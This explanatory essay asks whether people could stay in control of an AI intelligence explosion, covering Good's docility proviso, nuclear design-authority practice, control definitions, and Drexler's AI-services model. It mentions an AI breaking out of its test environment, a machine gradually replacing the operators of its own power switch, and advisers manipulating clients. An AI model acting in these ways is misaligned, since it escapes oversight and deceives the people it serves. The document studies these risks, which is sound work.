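# Could people stay in control of an intelligence explosion and order technologies from it?

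## What an intelligence explosion is, and what would make one controlled

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for progress that packs years of advances into months or less. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and it remained speculation for decades. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki, chief scientist of the leading AI company OpenAI, told the public that he expected the current pace to continue into AI that drives its own development. People disagree about whether humans could steer such a process, which would mean asking for technologies, judging the results and deciding which AI to build next.

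A laboratory might ask its AI for a cheap battery, a vaccine and a better AI. Within weeks, the laboratory could have a battery design with instructions for making it, a vaccine candidate, and a new model that beats the old one on every test the laboratory has. The staff could test the battery by charging it a thousand times. They could test the vaccine on animals and then on volunteers, which would take far longer than designing it did. The new AI is different because it would fill later orders, including the order for its own replacement. By accepting it, the staff would also accept, to some extent, how it will interpret and carry out everything people ask for later. If that acceptance became a formality, batteries and vaccines might keep arriving for quite a while before anybody noticed a difference.

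### Terms

An AI system is a trained model together with the software that runs it and the tools it can use. It is an agent when it pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for example by running code, reading the results and handing parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes how work inside the company, which makes the Claude models, changed from staff pasting short snippets out of a chatbot to agents delegating hours of work to one another. A successor is the next AI system, designed at least partly by the current one.

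Superintelligence means AI that far outdoes the best people at practically every kind of intellectual work. Pachocki points out that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without meeting that standard, if it surpasses people in enough respects while remaining worse than them in others.

An AI system is aligned if its aims fit what people intend or value. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment means that the AI tries to accomplish the goal in front of it. Value alignment is the ability to hold a set of principles and extend them sensibly to situations that are unclear, hostile or new. A laboratory that orders a battery relies mostly on goal alignment. If it orders a successor to its AI, value alignment also matters a great deal, because the work involves many choices that the order doesn't cover.

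Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Some definitions are stricter. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, define it as happening "without human involvement". Ginns and colleagues still think people may be able to oversee the process and stay in control of it. This is consistent with their definition, since people can decide whether to put an AI system into use even if they had no part in building it.

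AI systems could also build their own successors without causing an explosion, if each round were harder than the last and progress did not speed up. Or progress could explode while people still chose every research direction. A controlled intelligence explosion, in which people keep setting the goals, judging the results and deciding whether to take the next step, is therefore at least a coherent idea.

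### Good's argument and its proviso

Good was Alan Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, and saw early computers help win it. His 1965 paper contains a very short argument, which the documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes at length (Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*):

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
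2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Given the definition, it is hard to deny that such a machine could design a better one, but an explosion requires the improvements to continue. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more capability a machine gains by using its present capability to design better machines. If each round yields much less than the one before, capability levels off. Researchers now try to estimate those returns from the history of AI progress. John von Neumann made a similar point in 1949,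 when he lectured on automata that build other automata. Below a critical level of complexity, he said, each generation is simpler than its parent, but above it the process can become explosive.

Good's machine beats everyone at everything, but the loop needs only a machine that is good at AI research, so an explosion could start with systems that still do badly at many ordinary tasks. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other jobs, because it is mainly digital, offers many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that have unmatched data on how they do it.

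Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat has a point when he complains that writers almost always leave this condition out. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) ends its quotation of the passage just before the condition, though *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes it.

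Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so under his proviso the instructions would have to come from the machine itself. People could rely on them only if the machine was already docile, because one that was not docile could supply instructions too. The proviso also covers only the first machine, while the explosion consists of all the later ones. In the summary of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, ultraintelligent machines design every later one, on principles Good did not presume to guess. For the proviso to keep the explosion under control, docility would have to pass from each machine to the next through designs that no person made.

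Good gave other answers at other times, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012) collects several of them in a timeline. In 1959 Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why human control of the power switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend who should operate it, recommend that they be well paid, prefer older men with no fear for their jobs, and in time replace them with robots. Most of those steps would look like ordinary good management to the people approving them. In 1982 he wondered whether people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that must be solved to build an ethical one, which is circular in the same way as the proviso.

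Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". Barrat found the note among papers that Good's longtime assistant gave him. Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, a reason unrelated to their docility.

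### Loops in software and loops in hardware

AI research can accelerate itself in more than one way, and the differences matter for control because they determine how long people have between one generation of AI systems and the next. Chan and colleagues describe a software loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Because nothing has to leave the data centre, a laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as it exists.

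Davidson and colleagues separate this from two loops that run through hardware, and give each a rough time lag:

| What AI improves | Main source of delay | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|
| Software: algorithms, data, training methods | Training a new leading model | About 3 months, much less for refinements to an existing model |
| Chip technology: better designs and processes | Fitting new technology into factories and producing a stock of new chips | Many months |
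| Chip production: more chips | Building new factories | Years |

They expect the loops to start in that order, and the lags might shrink as AI speeds up the work. Even so, a process that depends on new chips or factories gives people more chances to intervene. It would most likely involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, and some of them might refuse to cooperate. The question of control is usually about software because an explosion that runs on software alone could take place on one company's computers, and the people in a position to refuse may all work for that company.

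### From uncontrolled to controlled

Good saw in 1959 that the explosion could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at a small California research group called the Singularity Institute, argued in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

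Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that control of an intelligence explosion would depend on the machine's goals. A system far more capable than people would tend to get its way, and almost any goal would give it reason to acquire resources and protect itself, so its builders would have to get the goals right before they lost control of the process. They therefore recommended putting work that reduces the risk ahead of work that increases it, a policy they called differential intellectual progress.

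Builders exercise this kind of control mostly before the explosion starts. Having people order technologies and approve each successor is more demanding, because they must stay in control throughout. An AI with excellent goals that ran the entire explosion without consulting anyone would probably satisfy Muehlhauser and Salamon, even though no person would be in charge.

### Three futures

Favaro and Clark set out three ways things could go from mid-2026.

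In one scenario, the trend stalls. More computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, energy and chips may run short, or a shock may cut their supply. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has stopped improving yet. That describes the trend fairly but is weak evidence about where it ends, because a curve that later flattens can look the same beforehand. *The intelligence explosion revisited* defends the related view that people vary so much in their ability to solve problems with the help of technology that machines would overtake them gradually, and human organisations could keep control of AI as this happened. Control is easier in that case because AI improves without an intelligence explosion.

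In another future, AI does most AI development while people set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could do what now takes 10,000 or even 100,000, and people and AI would together build the systems needed to check that AI output is trustworthy. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future. If progress were fast enough, it would amount to a controlled intelligence explosion.

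In the remaining scenario, AI systems build their successors on their own, at a pace that depends on computing power and how efficiently they use it. People shift to overseeing and verifying the work of what is effectively a laboratory run by machines. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this case. The systems might find alignment solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they can't find any. The rare misalignment of today's models might instead compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. Favaro and Clark add that people might be unable to build the tools they would need to determine which of these was happening.

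Much of the disagreement about control is over whether people can keep directing the work or must give way to AI that builds its successors alone. The pressure to give way comes from the time people take. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, nine for code and experiments and one for people to decide what to try next. If the nine days' work became a hundred times faster, the round would take about 26 hours, 24 of them spent on the human decision. Without the human step, it would take about two. As AI improves, that step takes up a larger share of each round. Anthropic has already met a mild version of this problem, with human review of code becoming a bottleneck as AI writes more of it.

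The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks the companies have in effect chosen to give up control. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes a head of research who gets an AI-written report on the next generation of models, then another before finishing the first, on projects that even leading experts do not understand. This person still nominally judges the results. The example shows a difficulty in how Anthropic divides the futures, because people have some checking role in both of the faster ones. The two differ in whether the checking can still change what happens next, and a company could lose that ability without changing anyone's job title.

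The argument that people can keep directing the work depends partly on what they still do better than AI. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had a Claude model judge whether other models proposed a better next step. The best model did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So people still contributed useful judgement in spring 2026, but a lead that is shrinking this fast is a poor reason to expect a permanent division of labour.

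People could also stay in the loop by choosing to accept slower progress, whether or not AI research still requires them. Pachocki says the core challenge is to automate AI research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", and thinks this will take both deliberate steering and coordinated slowdowns.

Whether people could control an intelligence explosion and whether they would keep control are separate questions. The first depends on whether people could have good grounds for accepting or rejecting a successor, or a technology, that they could not have designed. The second is about incentives, and I. J. Good gave up hope on it. Anthropic argues that a laboratory that pauses alone mainly changes which laboratory is ahead.

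Control might not be enough, because a group could order a weapon from an obedient AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that an explosion would bring. It argues that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI systems, even aligned ones.

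## What it takes to be in control of a design

Someone who claims to control a piece of work might mean that they stated its goal, chose among the options, understood the design, had the power to approve or refuse it, or could stop or undo it afterwards. A carpenter building a bookcase for her own house has all five kinds of control, so she has no reason to tell them apart. But a person can have any one of them without the others:

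- **Stating the goal.** A woman leaves money in her will for a new hospital. By the time anyone draws up plans, she cannot choose, understand, refuse or stop anything.
- **Choosing among options.** A city has decided to build a bridge and asks voters to pick one of two designs. The voters did not ask for a bridge, cannot follow the engineering, and have no way to vote for neither.
- **Understanding the design.** A retired engineer may know a reactor better than anyone on the site and have no say in what happens to it.
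- **Approving or refusing.** Shareholders vote on a merger that the directors negotiated. They can turn it down, but they cannot write different terms, few of them read the contract, and they cannot undo the merger later.
- **Stopping or reversing.** Anyone riding an escalator can press the red button without knowing how the machine works. The button will not undo a fall, so stopping and reversing can come apart too.

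People who order a technology from an AI state the goal by definition. The disagreement is over the other four requirements, especially how much control someone gains by approving a design they do not understand.

### Design authority

Design authority is the power to accept, change or reject a design based on one's own understanding of what it does and why. A manager who signs whatever the engineers send up without understanding it lacks this authority, as does a retired engineer who understands the design but no longer has a say in it.

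The nuclear industry has worked this idea out in detail because its plants outlast the people who design them. A reactor typically runs for 40 years, and sometimes for decades more. In that time staff retire, and some of the original design firms change hands or disappear. *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations throughout their Operating Life*, a 2003 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), therefore recommends that every plant operator set up a "design authority", a single body that approves all design changes and preserves the knowledge needed to judge them. An IAEA standard requires operators to have such a body, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets*.

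Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a design authority by both its power and its knowledge. In *Design Authority Capability* (2025), it is the part of a licensed operator with "the responsibility for, and the requisite knowledge to maintain the design integrity" of its plants throughout their lives. ONR expects the design authority to be independent of the people who run the plant, to report to the board, and to have formal authority to reject changes. It has less power to stop the plant, since ONR asks only that it be able to recommend suspending operations.

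ONR's list of what a design authority must know starts with "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is". The rest of the list covers:

- the experiments and research behind the design;
- the requirements it had to meet, and the limits within which the plant may run;
- the calculations, well enough to reproduce them if necessary;
- the tests that designers used to check the result;
- the assumptions made along the way, and what operating experience means for the design.

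Few operators know all this themselves. An operator can assign parts of the plant to "responsible designers", outside firms with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of, say, the steam generators. ONR accepts that an operator will normally rely on such a firm to reproduce the calculations. But the operator keeps overall responsibility and must know enough to understand the firm's results and what they mean for the rest of the plant.

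The IAEA's advisers note that in many other engineering industries, the original designer usually remains the design authority for as long as the product is in use. Aviation follows this pattern. Nuclear operators take on the role themselves, partly because each plant is often a unique combination of reactor, conventional equipment and site, so nobody else understands the whole plant. If a laboratory's AI designed its own successor, the aviation pattern would make that AI the design authority, while the nuclear pattern would give the role to the laboratory's staff, provided they could acquire the necessary knowledge.

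### The intelligent customer

A speaker at a 2014 symposium of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, said that a plant's owner is unlikely to be able to design one, and asked how it could then approve someone else's design. Part of the industry's answer is the "intelligent customer", an organisation that knows enough to judge what it buys. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the capability to see when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and evaluate and accept the result. The IAEA definition, which ONR also cites, requires only that the customer can specify a product and assess whether the delivered one meets the specification. A customer could meet the IAEA definition by writing careful orders and testing the deliveries, but ONR also expects it to supervise the work.

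When an operator hires a contractor to write its safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, ONR expects the operator to be able to tell whether the contractor is qualified, follows a suitable method, and uses the right data and assumptions. The operator must also understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and be able to lead the presentation of the argument. It does not need to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself.

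ONR's guidance allows the judge of a design to know less than the designer, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control designs that people could not have produced. But the gap ONR has in mind is between two groups of human engineers with similar training, and the customer can usually hire another firm to check the work. The guidance sets no limit on how wide the gap can get, probably because ONR has never needed one.

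### When the knowledge is lost

An operator that loses its design knowledge still has to make decisions about modifications, procedures and spare parts. The IAEA's advisers warn that it will make them without fully understanding how they affect safety, and that this makes accidents more likely. Human Factors 101's *The "Intelligent Customer"* adds that such an organisation may no longer understand its own safety case, which calls into question whether it can run the plant safely.

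The loss can go unnoticed in daily operation. According to IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), gaps may be discovered only when somebody plans a major change. During an earthquake upgrade, for example, one plant was replacing the switchgear that operates its emergency cooling. The manufacturer supplied parts that matched the old ones in "form, fit, function", a standard suited to ordinary commercial equipment, and the design authority approved them. In testing, the switch from normal to emergency power took more than 140 milliseconds instead of 100, and the new equipment failed. The design authority had not told its contractor about the timing requirement, and nobody had analysed the new parts' timing, although this equipment had a history of transfer-time problems. The manufacturer could have supplied parts with the right timing by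 special order, at extra cost and with some delay.

The design authority in this case had the title, the power to refuse, and a product that matched the order, but it did not know which features of the old parts mattered. A test caught the mistake, presumably only because someone had once known that the transfer time mattered and written a test for it.

In another case, engineers added booster pumps to a fire-suppression system. They left out relief valves because the fire code did not permit them there. But the system's water also cooled the plant, so a pressure code that required relief valves also applied. Water standing near hot steam lines expanded, and the pressure rose too high. The engineers had followed a relevant code, and the problem came from how two parts of the plant interacted. This is why ONR wants the design authority to understand the design in its totality.

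Operators can try to rebuild what they have lost, but some have abandoned such projects or cut them back after underestimating the work. The IAEA warns that any attempt at a complete reconstruction will probably fail. Reconstruction is this difficult even though people designed these plants and wrote down many of their reasons.

### Control over something that acts

A reactor design does not pursue goals, but an AI can, so controlling one takes more than judging its design. In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines meaningful human control as requiring five properties. In plain terms, they are:

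1. comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why;
2. goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve;
3. behavioural boundaries: there are limits on what it may do, and the limits hold;
4. decision override: they can overrule particular decisions;
5. emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

Aguirre argues that people could not have this kind of control over a superintelligence. Most of his five properties correspond to something a design authority or a customer would also want. The main addition is behavioural boundaries, which matter because an AI agent does many things that nobody approves individually. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks for guarantees here, meaning a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. He also wants people to keep the key decisions.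 His properties do not include choosing among options, so an AI could in principle satisfy all five while only ever showing people one proposal.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to get done. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where success is not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Nobody can control whether they win a fair lottery, because luck is not reliable. On this account, being in control takes four things:

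- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinates or subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal well enough.

Someone can have control in this sense at one level and lack it at another. A delivery company controls whether its parcels arrive, although its drivers decide how to drive. Likewise, a laboratory that reliably got the batteries it ordered would control its battery supply even if none of its staff could explain the chemistry. Under Aguirre's definition, however, the missing explanation would be a failure of control.

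The two accounts are closer than this suggests. Chin and colleagues also hold that decision-makers need a good model of what they are trying to influence, an idea they take from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The model only has to predict how the thing will respond. A shepherd can predict how sheep will behave without knowing their anatomy, and repeated testing can show how a battery will behave. Predicting what a successor AI will do in situations it has never encountered is much harder and probably requires knowing what the AI is trying to achieve.

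The capacity condition comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956). In its simplest form, the law applies when *D* different disturbances can occur, a controller has *R* possible responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. However the controller chooses its responses, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain possible. With twelve disturbances and three responses, there are at least four possible outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the controller needs twelve responses, one for each disturbance.

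The strength and speed of a system's responses matter as well as their number. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks the variety it needs, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety), and only effective variety counts towards control.

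A person who can only approve or refuse designs can still keep bad ones out, if they can tell which ones are bad. Under the counting rule, two responses would normally be too few for a design that could go wrong in many ways. Refusal is an exception because it stops the design from being built, whatever the flaw is. But to get a good design, the person has to keep refusing until the designer produces one, which leaves the search to the designer. This is one reason to include the power to change a design in design authority.

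### Four cases

The definitions can be tried out on four familiar relationships:

| Who decides, and who does the work | Options | Understanding | Refusal | Stopping or undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and surgeon | Several treatments, or none | In outline | Yes, beforehand | Rarely, once surgery starts |
| Client and architect | Sketches and revisions | The plan, but not the calculations | Yes | Cheap on paper, expensive in concrete |
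| Minister and civil service | Those that officials prepare | Partial | Yes | Often, by a new decision |
| Person who approves everything unread | None considered | None | On paper | Only after something visibly goes wrong |

A patient decides whether to have a hip replacement but has almost no say in how the surgeon does it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can have good reason to follow an authority whose reasoning they do not understand, as long as they can assess its track record. The patient can do this because the surgeon has replaced hundreds of hips, another surgeon can give a second opinion, and the patient will find out whether walking still hurts. Without these checks, the patient's consent would mean much less. A laboratory that orders a battery is in a similar position to the patient, but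 ordering a successor AI is more like agreeing to an operation that nobody has ever had, with no track record to assess.

The client has something closer to design authority. She can read the floor plan, ask why a corridor is so narrow, weigh the answer and have the architect redraw it. She depends on an engineer or a building inspector to check the structural calculations. Her authority is real because she can follow the parts of the design she cares about and can take the drawings to someone else. It also grows with experience. A hospital trust that has commissioned ten buildings will get more out of an architect than a couple building their first house, even under an identical contract.

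A minister may run a department whose officials know far more than she does and will still be there after she leaves. They also write the options she chooses from. If an official gives her three options and two are plainly bad, the official has more or less made the decision. Rost notes that delegating to expert bodies works because those who delegate can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. So the minister has real authority as long as she can learn how a policy is going from people her officials do not control, such as auditors, outside experts and the public, and can change course when it goes badly. Knowing more does not give her officials the right to decide, and the philosopher David Estlund calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". But if she cannot tell good advice from bad, her officials may in practice make the decisions, even though she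 keeps the right to make them. Rost argues that, with an AI far more capable than the people overseeing it, checks that work independently in ordinary government would start to fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee.

A person who approves every proposal unread could reject one but never does. An approval that would have been given whatever the proposal contained adds only a delay and someone to blame. The head of research in Piper's account, who receives a new AI-written report before finishing the last one, is getting close to this position.

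A director who approves a thousand-page safety case without reading it can still have real authority over the decision, if the staff advising them have read it, are competent and are free to object. Reading a random sample of proposals also helps. Someone who reads one proposal in twenty, and can recognise a bad one, has about a 64% chance of catching at least one of twenty bad proposals, which may be enough to expose a designer who keeps producing them. But if there is only one bad proposal, the chance of catching it is 5%, which is too low when the proposal is for a successor that people could not shut down later.

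## The case for ordering technologies from AI as a service

Optimists about an intelligence explosion tend to picture something like the relationship between a client and an architect. People say what they want, AI systems work out ways to provide it, and people choose among them. As an argument, the case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can have superhuman abilities without being a single agent that pursues aims of its own.
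2. People can split large tasks, including AI research, into bounded ones, each with its own scope, budget and end point.
3. People can make the important choices at the joints, where one bounded task ends and another begins.
4. So people can order technologies they could never have designed, and stay in charge while they do it.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has developed this argument in the most detail. It also depends on people being able to tell good proposals from bad ones, which the premises don't state.

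### The Omega team

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which people order technologies from an AI and get them. The Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company, build a system called Prometheus that specializes in programming AI systems. They start it on a Friday morning, and by 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once. By 2 p.m. they have version 5.0, which does far better on their benchmarks than they had hoped, and by nightfall they have put version 10.0 to work.

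The Omegas first use Prometheus to make money. It does small paid jobs on an online marketplace, then produces animated films and series that earn much more. They use the profits to set up technology companies around the world, which turn Prometheus's designs into products. Later the Omegas move into news and politics, and by the end they more or less run the world.

None of the Omegas could have designed the products, but they don't need to. They choose what to order and when, they can see whether a film sells or a machine works, and they can drop a project that goes badly. This is roughly what the optimists hope for, apart from the ending, in which a handful of people govern everyone else. The weak point is the first day, when Prometheus replaces itself nine times between morning and nightfall, and the check Tegmark describes is how well the new versions perform. Every later order goes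 to version 10.0, so the Omegas' control depends on a system they accepted because it was good at programming.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Prometheus takes an order, carries it out and waits for the next one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a system of this kind a genie in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared four types of superintelligent AI. They differ in how much the AI does between one human decision and the next:

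| Type | What it might do about batteries | When people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers a question about how to make a better one | Before asking, and before acting on the answer |
| Genie | Carries out a command to produce one, then waits | Before each command |
| Sovereign | Pursues a broad, lasting mandate, such as improving the energy supply, and turns to batteries if they would help | When they set the mandate |
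| Tool | Computes a design, as ordinary software would, without pursuing a goal | Each time they use it |

Bostrom thought genies and oracles were more alike than they seem. A genie could describe the likely result of a command and wait for confirmation before acting, which would make it more like an oracle, and an oracle's answers affect the world as soon as somebody acts on them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for building AI as a tool rather than an agent in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. He described an agent as a system that calculates which action would best serve some goal and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the answer, with its likely consequences and the main alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. A driver who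 dislikes the route can ask for another, and nothing in the software pushes her towards the first one.

An AI that only gives advice can still be dangerous if its makers reward it for what happens afterwards. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a discussion thread that followed Karnofsky's post, contains an example. An AI with the job of eliminating a disease gives a patient such a terrifying report that he kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. One participant answers that a true tool would keep finding the best answer separate from deciding how to present it.

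*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes this separation more exact by scoring each design an AI adviser offers on what it would achieve if the client accepted it. Suppose the adviser can offer one of two designs. The client would gain 10 from the better design, but it is hard to explain and she has only a 50% chance of accepting it. She would gain 7 from the worse design, which sounds so attractive that she has a 90% chance of accepting it. Refusing gains her nothing. If the adviser is scored on what actually happens, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the better design and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 for the worse one. It will offer the worse one, and could score higher still by hiding the drawbacks. Under Drexler's scoring, the designs score 10 and 7, so the adviser does best by offering the better one and gains nothing by being persuasive.

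Drexler admits that competition could still favour manipulative advisers, because customers may choose advice that appeals to them. Companies also train chatbots partly on what people approve of, which is closer to the scoring rule he warns against than to the one he recommends.

### AI research as a set of services

Most of Drexler's 2019 report is about what he calls comprehensive AI services, where a service is a task that a system performs for a client. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a sympathetic account by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains the idea with Google Translate. A superintelligent version might know hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns, but it would still only translate. Alexander compares this with physical technology, where the car, the crane and the gun are separate machines even though one human body can run, lift and fight.

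Drexler argues that general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and that people can get it from a collection of services like translators and route planners, as long as some of the services build new AI systems to order. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires a machine that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these jobs, research speeds up, and Drexler sees no obvious limit to how fast it could go. He therefore accepts Good's intelligence explosion, but he describes one in which "stable systems build stable systems" rather than one in which a machine rewrites itself.

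AI can work as a service because developers can separate learning from competence, which normally go together in people. A brilliant chemist who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard chemistry problems. Similarly, developers can train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, and it will not change after the tests. If they want a better model, they build it separately and test that too.

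Drexler also expects efficiency to help with safety. When developers optimise a system to do a bounded job with little time and computation, they penalise any it spends on something else, so the system should have little room for schemes of its own. This seems right for schemes unrelated to the job. But the same pressure could favour shortcuts, because a system that cheats on a task may use less time and computation than one that does the work.

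Drexler argues that a task as large as medical research would sensibly be divided among separate systems, not given to one machine as a single job. These systems would develop techniques, model cells, run experiments and compare funding proposals. Physicians, patients, regulators and legislatures would make decisions along the way, as they do now. This is his reply to the common worry that a superintelligence ordered to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, since a system that models cells, for example, would have no reason to kidnap anyone.

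Drexler describes three ways people can be involved in AI research. They can participate by doing some of the steps, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it so that they can step in when something looks wrong. Only participation has to slow the research down. He therefore thinks basic research could run at full speed without people doing any of the steps, because new algorithms and training methods need not affect the world until somebody builds an application with them. This looked safer in 2019 than it does now, because laboratories now use agents for research, and a new model can start acting on a company's computers as soon as the research staff use it, long before any customer does.

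### Whether tools stay tools

Drexler's critics object that agents are more useful than tools, so people will turn their tools into agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an AI that only advises is slower and less valuable, because it has to wait for a person to act on its advice. He says it will also be less intelligent, because thinking well involves choosing actions. An agent can decide which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and when to look something up or run an experiment.

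*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool AI would recommend. Suppose a manager asks a tool AI for the best plan her company could carry out with its resources. Those resources include the AI, which may be better at carrying out plans than any of her staff. The best plan may therefore put the AI in charge of carrying it out, and a tool that was honest and good at planning would recommend that plan.

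Drexler replies that customers want results, such as a spacecraft design or good care for a patient. If they can order any service they need, he argues, they would gain nothing more from a self-improving agent. Some of the services can themselves be agents, provided each is a stable product made for a task. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought services would be less effective than a full agent in some respects, and he expected this to create pressure to build the agent. He wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

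Drexler sees no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He accepts that the services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he thinks somebody will probably build them unless others prevent it. He hopes that people will by then have services strong enough to contain such agents.

The products of 2025 and 2026 show that Gwern was right that companies would sell agents. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on a customer's behalf, and a month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and runs software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies build agents because they make business sense and users want them. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Gwern had in mind, has also become a standard way to make models reason better, which lends some support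 to his claim that agents would be more intelligent.

Drexler can still point out that most of these agents do a job for a client and then stop. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) describes "agentic" workflows as a way of organising work on tasks, without any AI pursuing goals of its own. This is a fair description of how people mostly use them, but limiting an agent's task doesn't guarantee that its methods will stay within limits. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, when OpenAI's o1 model met a broken test, it got out of its test environment to fix the problem. The points where a person approves the next step are also easy to remove. Claude Code normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can turn these requests off.

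So the argument for ordering technologies from AI has to hold even if the AI systems are agents. Drexler's more recent versions of the argument allow for this by relying less on what kind of AI does the work and more on how people organise the work.

### One order, from goal to test

In 2019 Drexler mostly pictured narrow systems. Large language models turned out to be broad, and one model can now both draft a contract and debug a program. Drexler responded in *The open agency model* by dividing up roles instead of abilities. The same very capable model could fill every role, as long as proposing a plan, criticising it, choosing it and carrying it out remain separate jobs. In June 2025 Drexler wrote on his blog, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist "becomes a specialized role".

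In his 2026 framework, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". People would apply it to one job after another, much as they apply money or electricity, and they would organise the work as large organisations already do. Space agencies get spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody at the agency understands everything about the mission.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already sketched how an engineering order could pass through such a system. Combined with the later accounts, a laboratory's request for a cheap battery might go like this:

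1. The staff describe the battery they want in words and sketches. An interface system turns the description into a formal specification, asks about anything ambiguous and reports requirements that contradict each other.
2. Several AI systems propose designs, test them in simulation and improve the ones that score well. They can reuse ideas from a catalogue of earlier designs.
3. Other systems criticise the proposals. They look for ways the battery could fail and for side effects that people would object to.
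4. The staff get a short list with the costs, benefits and risks of each design. One battery is the cheapest, another lasts longest, and a third avoids a scarce metal. A design that is worse than another in every respect doesn't make the list. The staff choose one, ask for changes or reject them all.
5. Separate systems order materials, write manufacturing instructions and build a prototype, each with a fixed budget and deadline.
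6. The laboratory tests the prototype. People use the results to revise the design, or to revise what they asked for.

Drexler thinks this arrangement removes much of the usual reason for an AI to resist correction, because the planning systems produce many proposals, most of which are discarded, and revision is a planned part of the process. He wrote the framework essay in a similar way, having Anthropic's Claude summarise the core of his earlier articles, then steering the revisions and editing the result.

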